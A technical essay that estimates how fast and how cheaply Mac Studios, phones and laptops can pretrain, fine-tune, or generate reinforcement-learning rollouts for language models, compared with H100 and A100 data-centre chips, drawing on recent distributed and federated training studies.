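In *Towards Training Private LLMs*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all 9 billion weights of a Qwen3 model on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the four machines together processed 1,210 tokens per second, or about 300 each. Assuming 6 FLOP per weight per token, each Mac trained at about 16 trillion FLOP per second, which is 58% of its nominal peak and about 15 times the iPhone 17 Pro's sustained rate.

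A single H100 processed 1,045 tokens per second in the same comparison, slightly fewer than four Macs, but it was apparently running in FP32 without its matrix units. Its result works out to 56 trillion FLOP per second, close to the 67 trillion that Huang and colleagues list as its FP32 peak and far below its 16-bit peak of 990 trillion. Its smaller memory also limited it to one text at a time, while each Mac handled 12. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 would process about 7,300 tokens per second, which would match 24 of these Macs.

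The Macs have an advantage with long texts. Huang and colleagues calculate that training this model on a single text of 16,384 tokens takes at least 215 GB of memory, even with a simple optimizer that stores no running averages, so an H100 would have to share the work with other chips. A single Mac trained the model on texts of 17,408 tokens, at 264 tokens per second.

A second experiment took place at Skywalker Sound, the sound studio for the *Star Wars* films. The studio owns more than 200 M4 Max Mac Studios, and about half of them sit idle at night. *MCCL* (Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets these Macs train PyTorch models together. On an image model with 114 million weights, one Mac processed 198 images per second.

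An A100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that preceded the H100, processed 340 images per second in full FP32 and 1,088 in TF32, a less precise format that uses its matrix units. At the TF32 speed, one A100 equals 5.5 Macs. Training in BF16 would widen the gap, since the M4 Max has no matrix units to speed it up. Its measured speed on large matrix multiplications rose only from 13.4 trillion FLOP per second in FP32 to 15.1 trillion in BF16.

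Some of Sasso and colleagues' audio models also stopped improving, with no error message, when trained on longer clips. This happened because Apple's GPU software computed wrong gradients for one common audio operation on inputs of more than 65,535 samples. In a test, the model's loss rose from 1.8 to 5.5 instead of falling to 0.9. The faulty MLX routine on the iPhone similarly worked in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. Anyone training on Apple's hardware would benefit from checking gradients against a CPU, as Skywalker's engineers now do for every new model.

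At its full 270 watts, the M3 Ultra's 16 trillion FLOP per second works out to 0.06 trillion FLOP per joule, about a fifth of what the iPhone 17 Pro achieved. The phone had matrix units and used lower-precision numbers. If the M5 Ultra trains 3.3 to 4 times as fast as the M3 Ultra, in line with Apple's figures for CopyCat and prompt processing, it would reach 54 to 65 trillion FLOP per second. At about 60 trillion and its rated maximum of 480 watts, it would achieve 0.13 trillion FLOP per joule, about a third of an H100's efficiency when the H100's share of server power is included.

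### A model that fits but takes a century to train

At 16 bytes per weight, a 512 GB Mac can hold the full training state of a model with 32 billion weights, or about 28 billion if 64 GB goes to activations and the operating system. A single H100 has room for 5 billion. The state of an 8-billion-weight model would fill all 128 GB of an M5 Max, leaving no memory for anything else.

More memory doesn't make the arithmetic faster. Pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens requires 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. At 15 trillion FLOP per second, that takes 3.2 billion seconds, about a century.

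| Hardware | Training rate, TFLOP/s | Time to pretrain |
|---|---|---|
| M4 Max, at its measured BF16 matrix rate | 15 | 101 years |
| M3 Ultra, at its measured fine-tuning rate | 16 | 93 years |
| M5 Ultra, estimated | 54–65 | 23–28 years |
| One H100 at 40% utilisation | 396 | 3.8 years |
| Eight H100s at 40% utilisation | 3,168 | 175 days |

The table accounts only for arithmetic, so it includes the single H100 and the M4 Max even though this model's training state would leave too little memory on either for training to run. The 28-billion-weight model that fits on the largest Mac would take 3.5 times as long to train on the same number of tokens, or 80 to 100 years even on an M5 Ultra.

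Fine-tuning is practical because it uses much less text. At Huang and colleagues' speed, an M3 Ultra could fine-tune every weight of the 9-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens in about nine hours. A LoRA adapter for a 70-billion-weight model takes 280 billion FLOP per token, so an M5 Ultra at 60 trillion FLOP per second could train one on the same amount of text in about 13 hours. The model's 16-bit weights take up 140 GB, which is far too much for any gaming card but fits easily in the 256 GB version of the Mac.

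Mixture-of-experts models should suit these machines particularly well. These models need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do, and a Mac has much more memory relative to its speed than a data-centre chip does.

### Linking Macs together

People have mostly linked Macs to run models that are too large for one machine. Sasso and colleagues note that exo, a popular program for linking them, is designed for inference, and Apple says that four Mac Studios run inference up to three times as fast as one. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a cluster with 1.5 TB of combined memory. The largest earlier training result that Sasso and colleagues knew of was a model with just 1.7 million weights, trained on 16 Mac minis.

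Both 2026 experiments used data parallelism, the simplest way to share training. Each Mac holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text or images. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same update. This combines their speed, but the model and its training state must still fit in one Mac's memory. Four 512 GB Macs have 2 TB in total, in theory enough for the training state of about 128 billion weights, but keeping a full copy on each limits the model to about 28 billion. Sasso and colleagues' software includes the operations needed to divide a model's training state among machines, but none of their jobs used them.

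#### How fast the links are

Macs can exchange data over Ethernet or Thunderbolt 5 cables. Since macOS 26.2, Apple has supported RDMA (remote direct memory access) over Thunderbolt, which moves data between machines with much less work by the operating system. MLX uses RDMA through a component called JACCL. Huang and colleagues measured a delay of 21 microseconds for small messages with RDMA, compared with 211 over Ethernet. Short delays matter most for inference, where machines sharing a model exchange small messages at every layer.

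Training depends more on bandwidth. Thunderbolt 5 nominally carries 80 gigabits per second in each direction, but Huang and colleagues got only about 20 from each cable. RDMA also needs a direct cable between every pair of Macs. With four machines and one cable per pair, Apple's software averaged gradients at 5.6 gigabits per second, barely faster than the 5.5 it reached over built-in Ethernet. Huang and colleagues raised this to 11.6 by using two cables per pair and several CPU threads.

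Data-centre links are much faster. Sasso and colleagues give 900 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's NVLink, which connects chips inside a server, and 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for InfiniBand, which connects servers. NVLink is therefore 360 times as fast as one Thunderbolt cable in these tests, and InfiniBand is 20 times as fast.

#### Hiding the exchange

Slow links delay training less if the machines exchange gradients while they are still computing. The backward pass computes the last layers' gradients first, so the CPUs can start averaging those while the GPUs work on earlier layers.

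In Huang and colleagues' test with long texts, one Mac took 66 seconds per step. The 9-billion-weight model has 36 GB of FP32 gradients, which would take about 25 seconds to average at 11.6 gigabits per second. Four Macs took 95 seconds per step when they waited until the end of the backward pass to exchange gradients, and 74 seconds when they overlapped the exchange with the computation. With the overlap, the cluster processed 936 tokens per second, 3.5 times as many as one Mac.

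Faster GPUs will make the links more of a problem. If an M5 Ultra did the same computation 3.3 times as fast, each step would take 20 seconds, and the 25-second exchange could not finish in that time. Storing gradients in 16 bits would halve the exchange time, and processing more text between updates would leave more time for the exchange.

Skywalker's network scaled better because its test model was small. With 24 Macs on ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet, averaging 454 MB of gradients added only 55 milliseconds to a step of 1.29 seconds. The cluster reached 96% of the speed of 24 independent machines. The studio has also run training jobs for more than three weeks, which is good evidence that desktop Macs can sustain long workloads that phones can't.

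Sasso and colleagues estimate that 100 idle Macs match about 18 A100s while they are running. Using them for 12 hours a night would replace about $200,000 a year of rented computing, before accounting for electricity and interruptions. The researchers measured at most 24 machines, and the software can't yet release a Mac when an artist sits down to use it. A job that loses a machine has to restart from its last saved state.

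### What a room of Macs could do

Twenty M5 Ultra Mac Studios, each training at 60 trillion FLOP per second, would together do 1,200 trillion, about as much as three H100s at 40% utilisation. If the network didn't slow them down, they could pretrain a 1-billion-weight language model on 100 billion tokens in about six days, and the 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens in about 15 months.

10-gigabit Ethernet could probably keep up with training the larger model. Averaging 16 GB of 16-bit gradients would take about 25 seconds, which could overlap entirely with the backward pass if the room processed at least about 900,000 tokens per step, a normal amount for pretraining. Arithmetic therefore limits a room of Macs more than the network does, as long as the model fits on each machine.

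The room of Macs would be an expensive way to pretrain, costing about $446,000 with 512 GB in each Mac. A server with eight H100s, which Huang and colleagues price at around $300,000, would train more than 2.5 times as fast. Twenty of the 96 GB versions would cost about $136,000, but they would only roughly match the server's speed per dollar and could not hold the 8-billion-weight model's training state.

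Large-memory Macs are a much better buy for fine-tuning than for pretraining, especially for an organisation that wants to adapt a big model without sending its data elsewhere. Huang and colleagues had this use in mind, though they assumed a price of $10,000 for a 512 GB Mac, less than half of what Apple now charges. Pretraining a model to the EU's regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the room of Macs about 260 years.

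## Splitting one model's training across many phones and laptops

Twenty Macs can share a pretraining run because each has room for the whole model. Phones have much less memory, which limits how they can divide the work. They can either use data parallelism, as both Mac experiments did, with a whole copy of the model on every device, or use model parallelism, where each device holds only part of the model and exchanges activations with the others.

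### A whole copy on every phone

An app on the iPhone 17 Pro can use 6 GB of memory, enough to train a whole copy of a model with about 375 million weights. Ordinary laptops can often spare only 10 GB or less for training, according to *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025), and 10 GB is enough for 625 million weights.

Pooling phones to train such small models is hardly worth the effort. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, so one with 375 million weights needs 7.5 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation can do in 12 hours. Developers often train small models on far more text, but even a trillion tokens would take the same H100 only 66 days.

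*Orion-100B*, a post by the company Macrocosmos about training over the internet, makes a similar objection to giving each participant a whole copy of the model. It argues that this speeds up training that one participant could have done alone, and that when the model is large, "almost no one can join". *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same memory limit on graphics chips and addresses it by having each machine train only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

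### A piece on every phone

A model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. That could fit on 187 phones with 6 GB each, leaving no room for activations. Xue and colleagues put the total for Llama 2 70B, including activations, at 7 TB when each training step covers 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. That would fill about 1,200 phones. Recomputing activations would reduce the number of phones but require more arithmetic.

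Even a single layer of such a model is too big for one phone. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of nearly 0.9 billion weights each, and the training state of one layer takes about 14 GB. At least three phones would have to share each layer and exchange results partway through computing it. Xue and colleagues assume that a phone app gets only 512 MB of memory. At that limit, the whole model's training state alone would need 2,200 phones. The limit is too low for a new iPhone but may be realistic for the older and cheaper phones that many people own.

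Smaller models are easier to divide. Pluralis, a startup that trains models over the internet, gives each machine a few layers. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes a model with 7.5 billion weights in 32 layers. One layer has about 200 million weights and needs 3.2 GB of training state, so it would fit on a 6 GB phone. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each layer sends 67 MB of activations to the next layer and, in the backward pass, 67 MB of gradients to the previous layer.

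A phone training at 1 trillion FLOP per second would spend about 5 seconds computing its layer for that passage. Sending the data would take 18 seconds at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives as a typical home upload speed. Pluralis shortens this step by restricting the model so that the activations always lie in a small shared subspace and can be sent using a hundredth as many numbers. Sending then takes 0.2 seconds, and the phone's computing speed becomes the limit.

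Wider models should need even less communication relative to computation, because doubling a layer's width doubles the activations but quadruples the arithmetic. Phones can't benefit much from this, because a layer with more than 375 million weights doesn't fit on one phone, and phones that split a layer have to exchange data more often.

### The case for using idle phones

The most ambitious design for phones and laptops is CLEAVE, the system that Xue and colleagues propose. It cuts the work much finer than a layer. A data-centre server keeps the weights, the optimizer state and the training text. The devices only multiply matrices, which is more than 99% of the arithmetic. Each multiplication works like this:

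1. The server sends every device some rows of one matrix and some columns of the other.
2. The device multiplies them, which gives a small rectangular block of the answer.
3. The device uploads its block. The server puts the blocks together, does the minor operations in between and starts the next multiplication.

The design suits home connections, which download 2 to 10 times as fast as they upload, because the rows and columns a device downloads are usually larger than the block it sends back. Each device's share of the data shrinks as more devices join. If a phone drops out, the server only has to reassign that phone's block. The server can also catch faked results with little computation by testing a block against random vectors. Apart from rounding, the gradients are the same as in a data centre, so the model should learn equally well.

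Xue and colleagues report that CLEAVE trains about as fast as cloud GPUs and 4 to 10 times as fast as earlier systems for phones and laptops, and that it scales to 8,192 devices. These results all come from simulations, because they considered deploying thousands of devices infeasible. For the main comparison with the cloud, they set the devices' total bandwidth and achieved arithmetic speed equal to those of the GPUs. In their example, 512 devices count as three A100s. The comparison is a reasonable test of how well the server schedules the work, but it doesn't measure how much computing power the phones supply, because that was set in advance.

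Without this adjustment, they also estimate that training Llama 2 13B on one batch of 131,072 tokens would take 16.6 seconds on 512 devices and 33.6 seconds on a single A100 at its full rated speed. For Llama 2 70B, they estimate 30 seconds on 1,024 devices and 181 seconds on the A100.

### Seventeen seconds or twenty minutes

The 16.6 seconds come from a worked example that omits nearly all of the computation. A typical multiplication in this model produces 131,072 rows and 5,120 columns of results, or 671 million in all. In the example, each of the 512 devices receives 10 rows and 10 columns and computes 100 results. Together they compute about 51,000, less than 0.01% of the results needed.

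Each device has to compute 1.3 million results to finish the job. The download is smallest, at 23 MB, if those results form a square block of about 1,145 rows and 1,145 columns. At the 55 MB per second that Xue and colleagues assume, the download takes 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds in the example. Applying their formulas to every large weight multiplication in the forward and backward passes gives about 20 minutes per batch, if the devices keep no data between multiplications.

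A table elsewhere in the paper lists 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for the same model and batch on 1,024 devices. That is much closer to the corrected estimate than 16.6 seconds is. At that speed, a thousand phones and laptops would be about 31 times slower than one A100.

The assumed phone speed is also too high. Xue and colleagues use 5 to 7 trillion FLOP per second, but the iPhone 17 Pro sustained 1.0 to 1.1 trillion in Geyko and colleagues' tests, and a Snapdragon phone without a cooler averaged 0.58 trillion. The comparison with matched hardware assumes 30% utilisation, which lowers 6 trillion to 1.8 trillion, but the times in seconds are based on the full 6 trillion. Even Shen and colleagues, who make the boldest claims for pooled phones, acknowledge that makers still optimise phone chips for inference.

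For CLEAVE, though, the phone's computing speed hardly matters. Multiplying the 1,145-row block takes 2 milliseconds at 6 trillion FLOP per second and 13 milliseconds at 1 trillion. Either way, the phone spends nearly all of its time waiting for a 430-millisecond download. Faster neural processors would not help this design unless home connections also became many times faster.

By the same estimate, the server sends out about 30 terabytes for each batch. Xue and colleagues calculate that renting the server costs $4.46 an hour, about a fifth of the price of a machine with eight A100s, but they leave out the cloud provider's charges for outgoing data.

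### Energy and carbon

Earlier in 2025, the same group argued that training on idle devices would be better for the climate. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, trained a 125-million-weight model for 100 steps on a phone, a laptop and an Nvidia A5000 graphics card. The last column of the table follows from the model's size and the 819,200 tokens it processed:

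| Device | Power | Time | Energy | Training rate, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with Snapdragon 888 | 10 W | 3,510 s | 9.75 Wh | 0.17 |
| MacBook Pro with M2 Pro | 15 W | 480 s | 2 Wh | 1.3 |
| Nvidia A5000 | 220 W | 250 s | 15.28 Wh | 2.5 |

The phone used about two-thirds as much energy as the graphics card, and the laptop about an eighth as much. But the model was so small that the card reached less than a tenth of its rated FP32 speed of about 28 trillion FLOP per second. The card achieved 0.011 trillion FLOP per joule, while an H100 at 40% utilisation achieves about 0.33 trillion, even including its share of the energy for the server and cooling. The phone is about 19 times less efficient than the H100, and the laptop about 4 times less efficient.

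In a second test, with a 1.3-billion-weight model, 15 phones used 98 watt-hours, four laptops used 27 and the A5000 graphics card used 152. The phone and laptop figures include an allowance for Wi-Fi. The A5000 is again the only data-centre hardware in the comparison.

Manufacturing accounts for more than 80% of a phone's lifetime carbon emissions, and owners have already caused those emissions by buying the phone, so using it while it would otherwise sit idle adds only the emissions from the electricity. Xue and colleagues calculate that 69 phones or 15 laptops could replace one H100, which they say causes 7 tonnes of emissions over three years. They conclude that emissions would fall by a factor of 8 with phones or 4 with laptops, or 6 and 3.5 after allowing for communication.

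The estimate that 69 phones could replace an H100 assumes that the H100 runs at 267 trillion FLOP per second, so each phone would need to reach nearly 4 trillion. The phone tested in the same paper reached 0.17 trillion. Matching the H100 at that speed would take about 1,500 phones drawing 15 kilowatts, more than ten times the power of an H100 with its server and cooling. With a newer phone, the iPhone 17 Pro, about 250 would be enough, and they would draw a little over 1 kilowatt, roughly the same as the H100 setup. The saving would then be the emissions from making the server, as long as the extra use doesn't wear out the phones and their batteries sooner.

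Sending data also takes energy, around 0.001 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte according to the same paper. This adds little if the devices exchange little data. But at CLEAVE's 30 terabytes per batch, the network would use about 30 kilowatt-hours, while an H100 with its server and cooling would need less than 0.01 kilowatt-hours for the arithmetic.

### Sending less over a home connection

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges every gradient after every step. Epoch AI calculates how large a model could do this within ten minutes over a 60-megabit connection, with 32-bit gradients that each device has to both send and receive:

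60 million bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 600 million weights

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so one exchange would take about eight days. Its training took roughly 235,000 steps, so one exchange per step would take about 5,000 years in total.

Low-communication training greatly reduces the data devices must exchange. In a method called DiLoCo, each device trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then exchanges only the total change in its weights. In tests, devices trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, sending up to 500 times less data than if they had exchanged after every step. Devices can reduce the data further by rounding each number to 8 or 4 bits, or by sending only the largest changes. To limit the loss of quality, a device can save what it left out and add it to a later update.

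Devices can also send part of the model while they keep training. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, used only two of these methods. Its participants exchanged updates every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers. Each 100 steps took about 38 minutes, and the exchange that followed took 7 minutes. Epoch AI thinks the methods together could support much larger models, though nobody has tested them all in combination.

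Phones that each hold a whole copy of the model gain little from these savings. With 8-bit updates, a 375-million-weight model takes 100 seconds to exchange at 60 megabits per second, so a phone that exchanged once an hour would lose less than 3% of its time. Memory limits the size of the model a phone can train long before connection speed does. Large-memory Macs benefit much more. A 28-billion-weight model fits on a 512 GB Mac, and exchanging 4-bit updates for it would take about an hour over a home connection, which is tolerable once a day.

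### More devices, less progress from each

When devices exchange updates infrequently, training becomes less efficient as the number of copies of the model grows. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the copies drift apart when they train separately on different data. When the devices average their updates, the differences partly cancel out, which wastes some of the work.

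In experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase adds another factor of 1.5, 10,000 copies would need 6 times as much compute as a data centre to reach the same result. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the experiments.

It is bad news for phones because they are slow. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 at 40% utilisation takes nearly 400 iPhone 17 Pros, and each of them is a separate copy. H100s in the same building exchange gradients at every step and behave like a single copy, so they avoid the loss entirely. The table applies the same extrapolation to phones:

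| Phones, each with a whole copy | H100s with the same arithmetic speed | Extra compute needed | H100s that would learn as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 3.2 times | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 6 times | 4 |
| 1 million | 2,650 | 15 times | 180 |

The last row is little more than a guess, but the trend is clear enough. The table also assumes a model small enough to fit on every phone. Macrocosmos is more pessimistic about training in which each participant holds a whole copy of the model, and expects diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen participants.

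Dividing the model avoids part of this loss because many phones together hold one copy. With one layer per phone, 10,000 phones would form about 300 copies of Pluralis' model. The phones can also average gradients across copies at every step if they compress the gradients enough. But a single missing or slow phone can hold up all the others in its copy.

### What real training runs have used

Pluralis tested its method in public by training the 7.5-billion-weight model on 36 billion tokens for just over three weeks. Snewin reports more than 1,700 consumer GPUs and 303 active participants, many of them with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The model's loss fell to 2.75, about the same as in a comparison run on centralised hardware, which is good evidence that the compression works.

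The software had to cope with constant interruptions. Several machines held the same layers and averaged their gradients, but machines often left halfway through, and some could average with only 10% of their peers. A machine that missed a round carried on with outdated weights. To stop the copies from drifting too far apart, the machines also averaged some of their weights after every five steps. Machines that joined late first had to download 2.4 GB for each layer.

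At first, the software gave new machines work immediately to measure their speed. This slowed the whole run when slow GPUs kept joining and leaving, so Pluralis moved new machines to the end of the queue. An RTX 3090 gaming card was about five times as fast as the T4, and a phone at 1 trillion FLOP per second would have been slower than either.

The run used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, an average of about 890 trillion FLOP per second over three weeks. Two or three H100s could match that at 40% utilisation. The average for each of the 1,700 GPUs was only half a trillion FLOP per second, although Snewin gives the RTX 3090's speed as 35.6 trillion. Many of the GPUs took part for only some of the time, and waiting and failed rounds presumably account for the rest of the gap. On arithmetic alone, about 850 iPhone 17 Pros training without a break could have done the same work, but it would take many times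 that number if phones lost as much of their capacity as the GPUs did.

Larger runs have relied on data-centre hardware. INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP, and each participant needed at least 160 GB to hold the training state of a whole copy of the model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a bigger run that anyone could join without approval. The model scored slightly below Llama 2 70B on three benchmarks, a strong result for training over the internet. But each participant again needed a whole copy, and the training state of 72 billion weights takes more than a terabyte, too much for a phone or a normal laptop to hold.

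Even projects that call their work "edge" training, meaning outside large data centres, have used servers. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-weight Llama model on GPU servers at several universities. They planned to give each site a different part of the model, but university firewalls blocked the direct connections this required. Instead, each site trained a whole copy and exchanged updates through a central server, for example every ten minutes. Phones would also have trouble connecting directly, because mobile networks often change a device's address. *Minions* (Suchter, 2026) does use people's idle Macs, but for inference rather than training.

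No published pretraining run appears to have drawn a significant share of its computing power from phones or neural processors, despite interest in training over the internet. Epoch AI finds that the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for training at the leading companies. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than the companies' largest runs at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. The biggest active network it found trained at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the equivalent of 2,300 H100s at 40% utilisation or nearly 900,000 iPhone 17 Pros. People building such networks have good reason to look for spare data-centre chips and gaming cards before phones.

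### Volunteers

Folding@home, which runs protein simulations on volunteers' computers, is the best precedent for recruiting the public. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Matching that speed would take 2.3 million iPhone 17 Pros training nonstop, or about 7 million training for eight hours a night, before any loss from dividing the work. Volunteers' computers can run the protein simulations independently, but devices training one model must keep exchanging data. If 1% of devices dropped out each hour, the rate Xue and colleagues assume, a pool of a million phones would lose about three every second.

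## Work that needs only inference or small updates

Phones and laptops can contribute to training without helping to pretrain a large model. They can fine-tune a model on data that stays on the device, or run a model and send the text it generates to a data centre for training. Both need far less communication than splitting a model across devices.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model on their own data. Gao, Fernandez-Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Self-supervised Speech Representations*, describe the usual loop:

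1. A server sends the current model to a fraction of the available devices.
2. Each device trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. The devices send back their updated models, and the server averages them into a new one.

The server repeats this for many rounds. Low-communication pretraining works similarly, but it is meant to pool computing power, while federated learning mainly lets developers train on data they can't collect.

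Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses language models trained by federated learning. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than twenty models that suggest the next word or rank possible words as people type. The models had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small modern language model. Training a model usually took several thousand rounds, each typically using at least 6,500 devices from a population of 0.8 to 16.6 million. Devices could take part only under conditions such as charging and being on an unmetered connection.

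Google needed so many devices mainly for privacy. The server limits how much each device can change the model and adds random noise, so that the model can't memorise what one person typed. With more devices in each round, the server can add more noise without making the model much worse. In one comparison, a model trained with 6,500 devices per round and 13 times the noise reached about the same final quality as one trained with 500 devices.

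This training takes very little computation. If 6,500 phones each trained the largest model on 10,000 words per round, 3,000 rounds would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in a little over five hours.

#### How large the models can get

Larger models are much harder. Gao and colleagues estimated that federated pretraining of a speech model with 95 million weights, on fewer than 300 hours of speech, would take 15 days on ten Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers with built-in GPUs. They predicted that this kind of training would not be viable until 2027, when they expected such a board to match an Nvidia A40 data-centre card. Their timings imply that the A40 achieves about 3.4 trillion FLOP per second on this model, roughly three times what an iPhone 17 Pro can sustain when training adapters.

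LoRA makes federated fine-tuning easier because the devices exchange only adapters. In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on four Android phone models and on Jetson boards, connected by Wi-Fi. The largest language model was Gemma 3-1B, which has about 1 billion weights, and the training texts were only 64 or 128 tokens long. They left out iPhones because iOS limits memory and background jobs.

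This appears to be the largest language model for which researchers have clearly trained federated adapters on physical phones. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard federated method raised the score of a model with 0.5 billion weights from 63.2% to 77.7%. The model scored 80.2% when trained on all the data in one place and 72.0% when devices trained alone.

*FwdLLM* (2023) claims federated training of LLaMA-7B on Google's Pixel 7 Pro, using 4-bit weights and estimating gradients from forward passes alone. But it also gives a time for a 16-bit version on the same phone, which has 8 GB of memory. The 16-bit weights would take about 14 GB, so at least that result is probably an estimate or a simulation. Other "mobile" studies don't use phones. For example, *Efficient Collaborative LLM Fine-Tuning over Heterogeneous Mobile Devices* (2025) used only Jetson boards.

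Phones could probably go further, since Zheng and colleagues trained single-user adapters for a 4-billion-weight model. A small adapter takes up only a few megabytes, so communication would not be a problem. The phones would be more likely to run out of data. At its sustained speed, an iPhone 17 Pro processes about 300,000 tokens in an hour, far more than most people type in a day. A faster neural processor would finish sooner but would not add training data.

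### Why reinforcement learning needs so much inference

In reinforcement learning, a model might try the same maths problem 16 times. Each attempt is called a rollout. A program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the correct ones. Generating rollouts is ordinary inference, and the machines that do it don't have to communicate with each other.

Epoch AI points out that generating tokens takes more GPU time than the backward pass, even though generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, because the chip is idle for much of the time during generation while data arrives from memory. Many rollouts are also wasted. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, comparing them provides no training signal, and the system has to generate more.

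*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the best-known decentralised example, used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, at maths and coding. A central cluster did the training, while outside contributors generated 4,096 rollouts for each round of updates. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. If this counts only arithmetic, the contributors generated at least 12 to 14 tokens for every token the model trained on. Filtering could explain some of that, but the ratio may be high partly because it counts chips at their rated speed, although they were often waiting for memory.

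The contributors always worked with slightly outdated weights, because each new version took an average of 14 minutes to reach them. In tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, rollouts from weights up to four steps old worked as well as rollouts from current weights. This tolerance for delay makes reinforcement learning easier to spread over the internet than pretraining. INTELLECT-2's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose modestly, from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a test of following instructions fell slightly.

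No larger decentralised run appears to have followed in 2026. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. *ECHO-2* (2026) and *AuroraRL* (2026) both keep a central trainer and move generation to cheaper machines elsewhere, but those in *AuroraRL* have data-centre chips such as H100s and A100s. Centralised runs can be far larger. *RollArt* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of weights for a week on 3,000 GPUs.

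Networks that pay for rollouts also tend to attract powerful hardware. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model, one A100 running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts every six minutes. The top contributor produced more than 7,000, presumably with many GPUs.

### Fourteen Macs and one data-centre chip

Consumer computers can do this work, at least for a small model. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a 2026 run by Pluralis in which 14 Macs in four countries generated all the rollouts and a single Nvidia B200 did the training. The model had 8.3 billion weights and used roughly a billion of them for each token. It learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%.

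The Macs generated rollouts on their GPUs, not their Neural Engines. One with an M4 Pro chip could generate 428 tokens per second across 128 simultaneous rollouts, but each rollout progressed at only 3.3 tokens per second. By the time the rollouts finished, the weights used to generate them were out of date. Miahi settled on 64 at a time, which produced as many rollouts per hour and finished each one sooner. A MacBook with 18 GB of memory could handle only eight rollouts at a time while its owner was using it, and it crashed with 16.

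Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 supplied, but the training used little of the B200's computing power, so a Mac can't be counted as a fourteenth of a B200. The B200 trained on 256 rollouts about every 140 seconds. Even if each rollout was 5,000 tokens long, including search results, that would take only about 55 trillion FLOP per second, a small fraction of the peak rate of even the older H100. Miahi says thousands of Macs could join a run like this, but a larger fleet would also need more or faster training hardware.

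### Whether phones could join

#### Fitting the model in memory

A 4-bit model with 8 billion weights takes 4 GB, which fits within the iPhone 17 Pro's 6 GB app limit. A 4-bit model with 32 billion weights takes 16 GB, which is too much for a phone but fits on a laptop with 32 GB.

A device can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory, but only very slowly. Willison (2026) reports that a developer ran a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. The phone loaded the parts of the model needed for each token from storage. At that speed, a 6,000-token answer would take nearly three hours.

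#### The bandwidth limit

To write one token, an ordinary model has to read all its weights from memory. When a device works on one answer at a time, this sets a simple upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A recent high-end phone can read about 77 GB per second if it has a 64-bit memory connection running at 9.6 billion transfers per second. A thin laptop with a 128-bit connection at 8.5 billion transfers per second can read about 137 GB. These are the resulting limits for 4-bit models:

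| Device | Memory bandwidth | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 77 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s, but doesn't fit |
| Thin laptop | 137 GB/s | 34 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro with M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 154 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 838 tokens/s | 209 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a warm iPhone 16 Pro generated 23.7 tokens per second with a 1.5-billion-weight model. If speed falls in proportion to model size, it would generate about 4 tokens per second with 8 billion weights.

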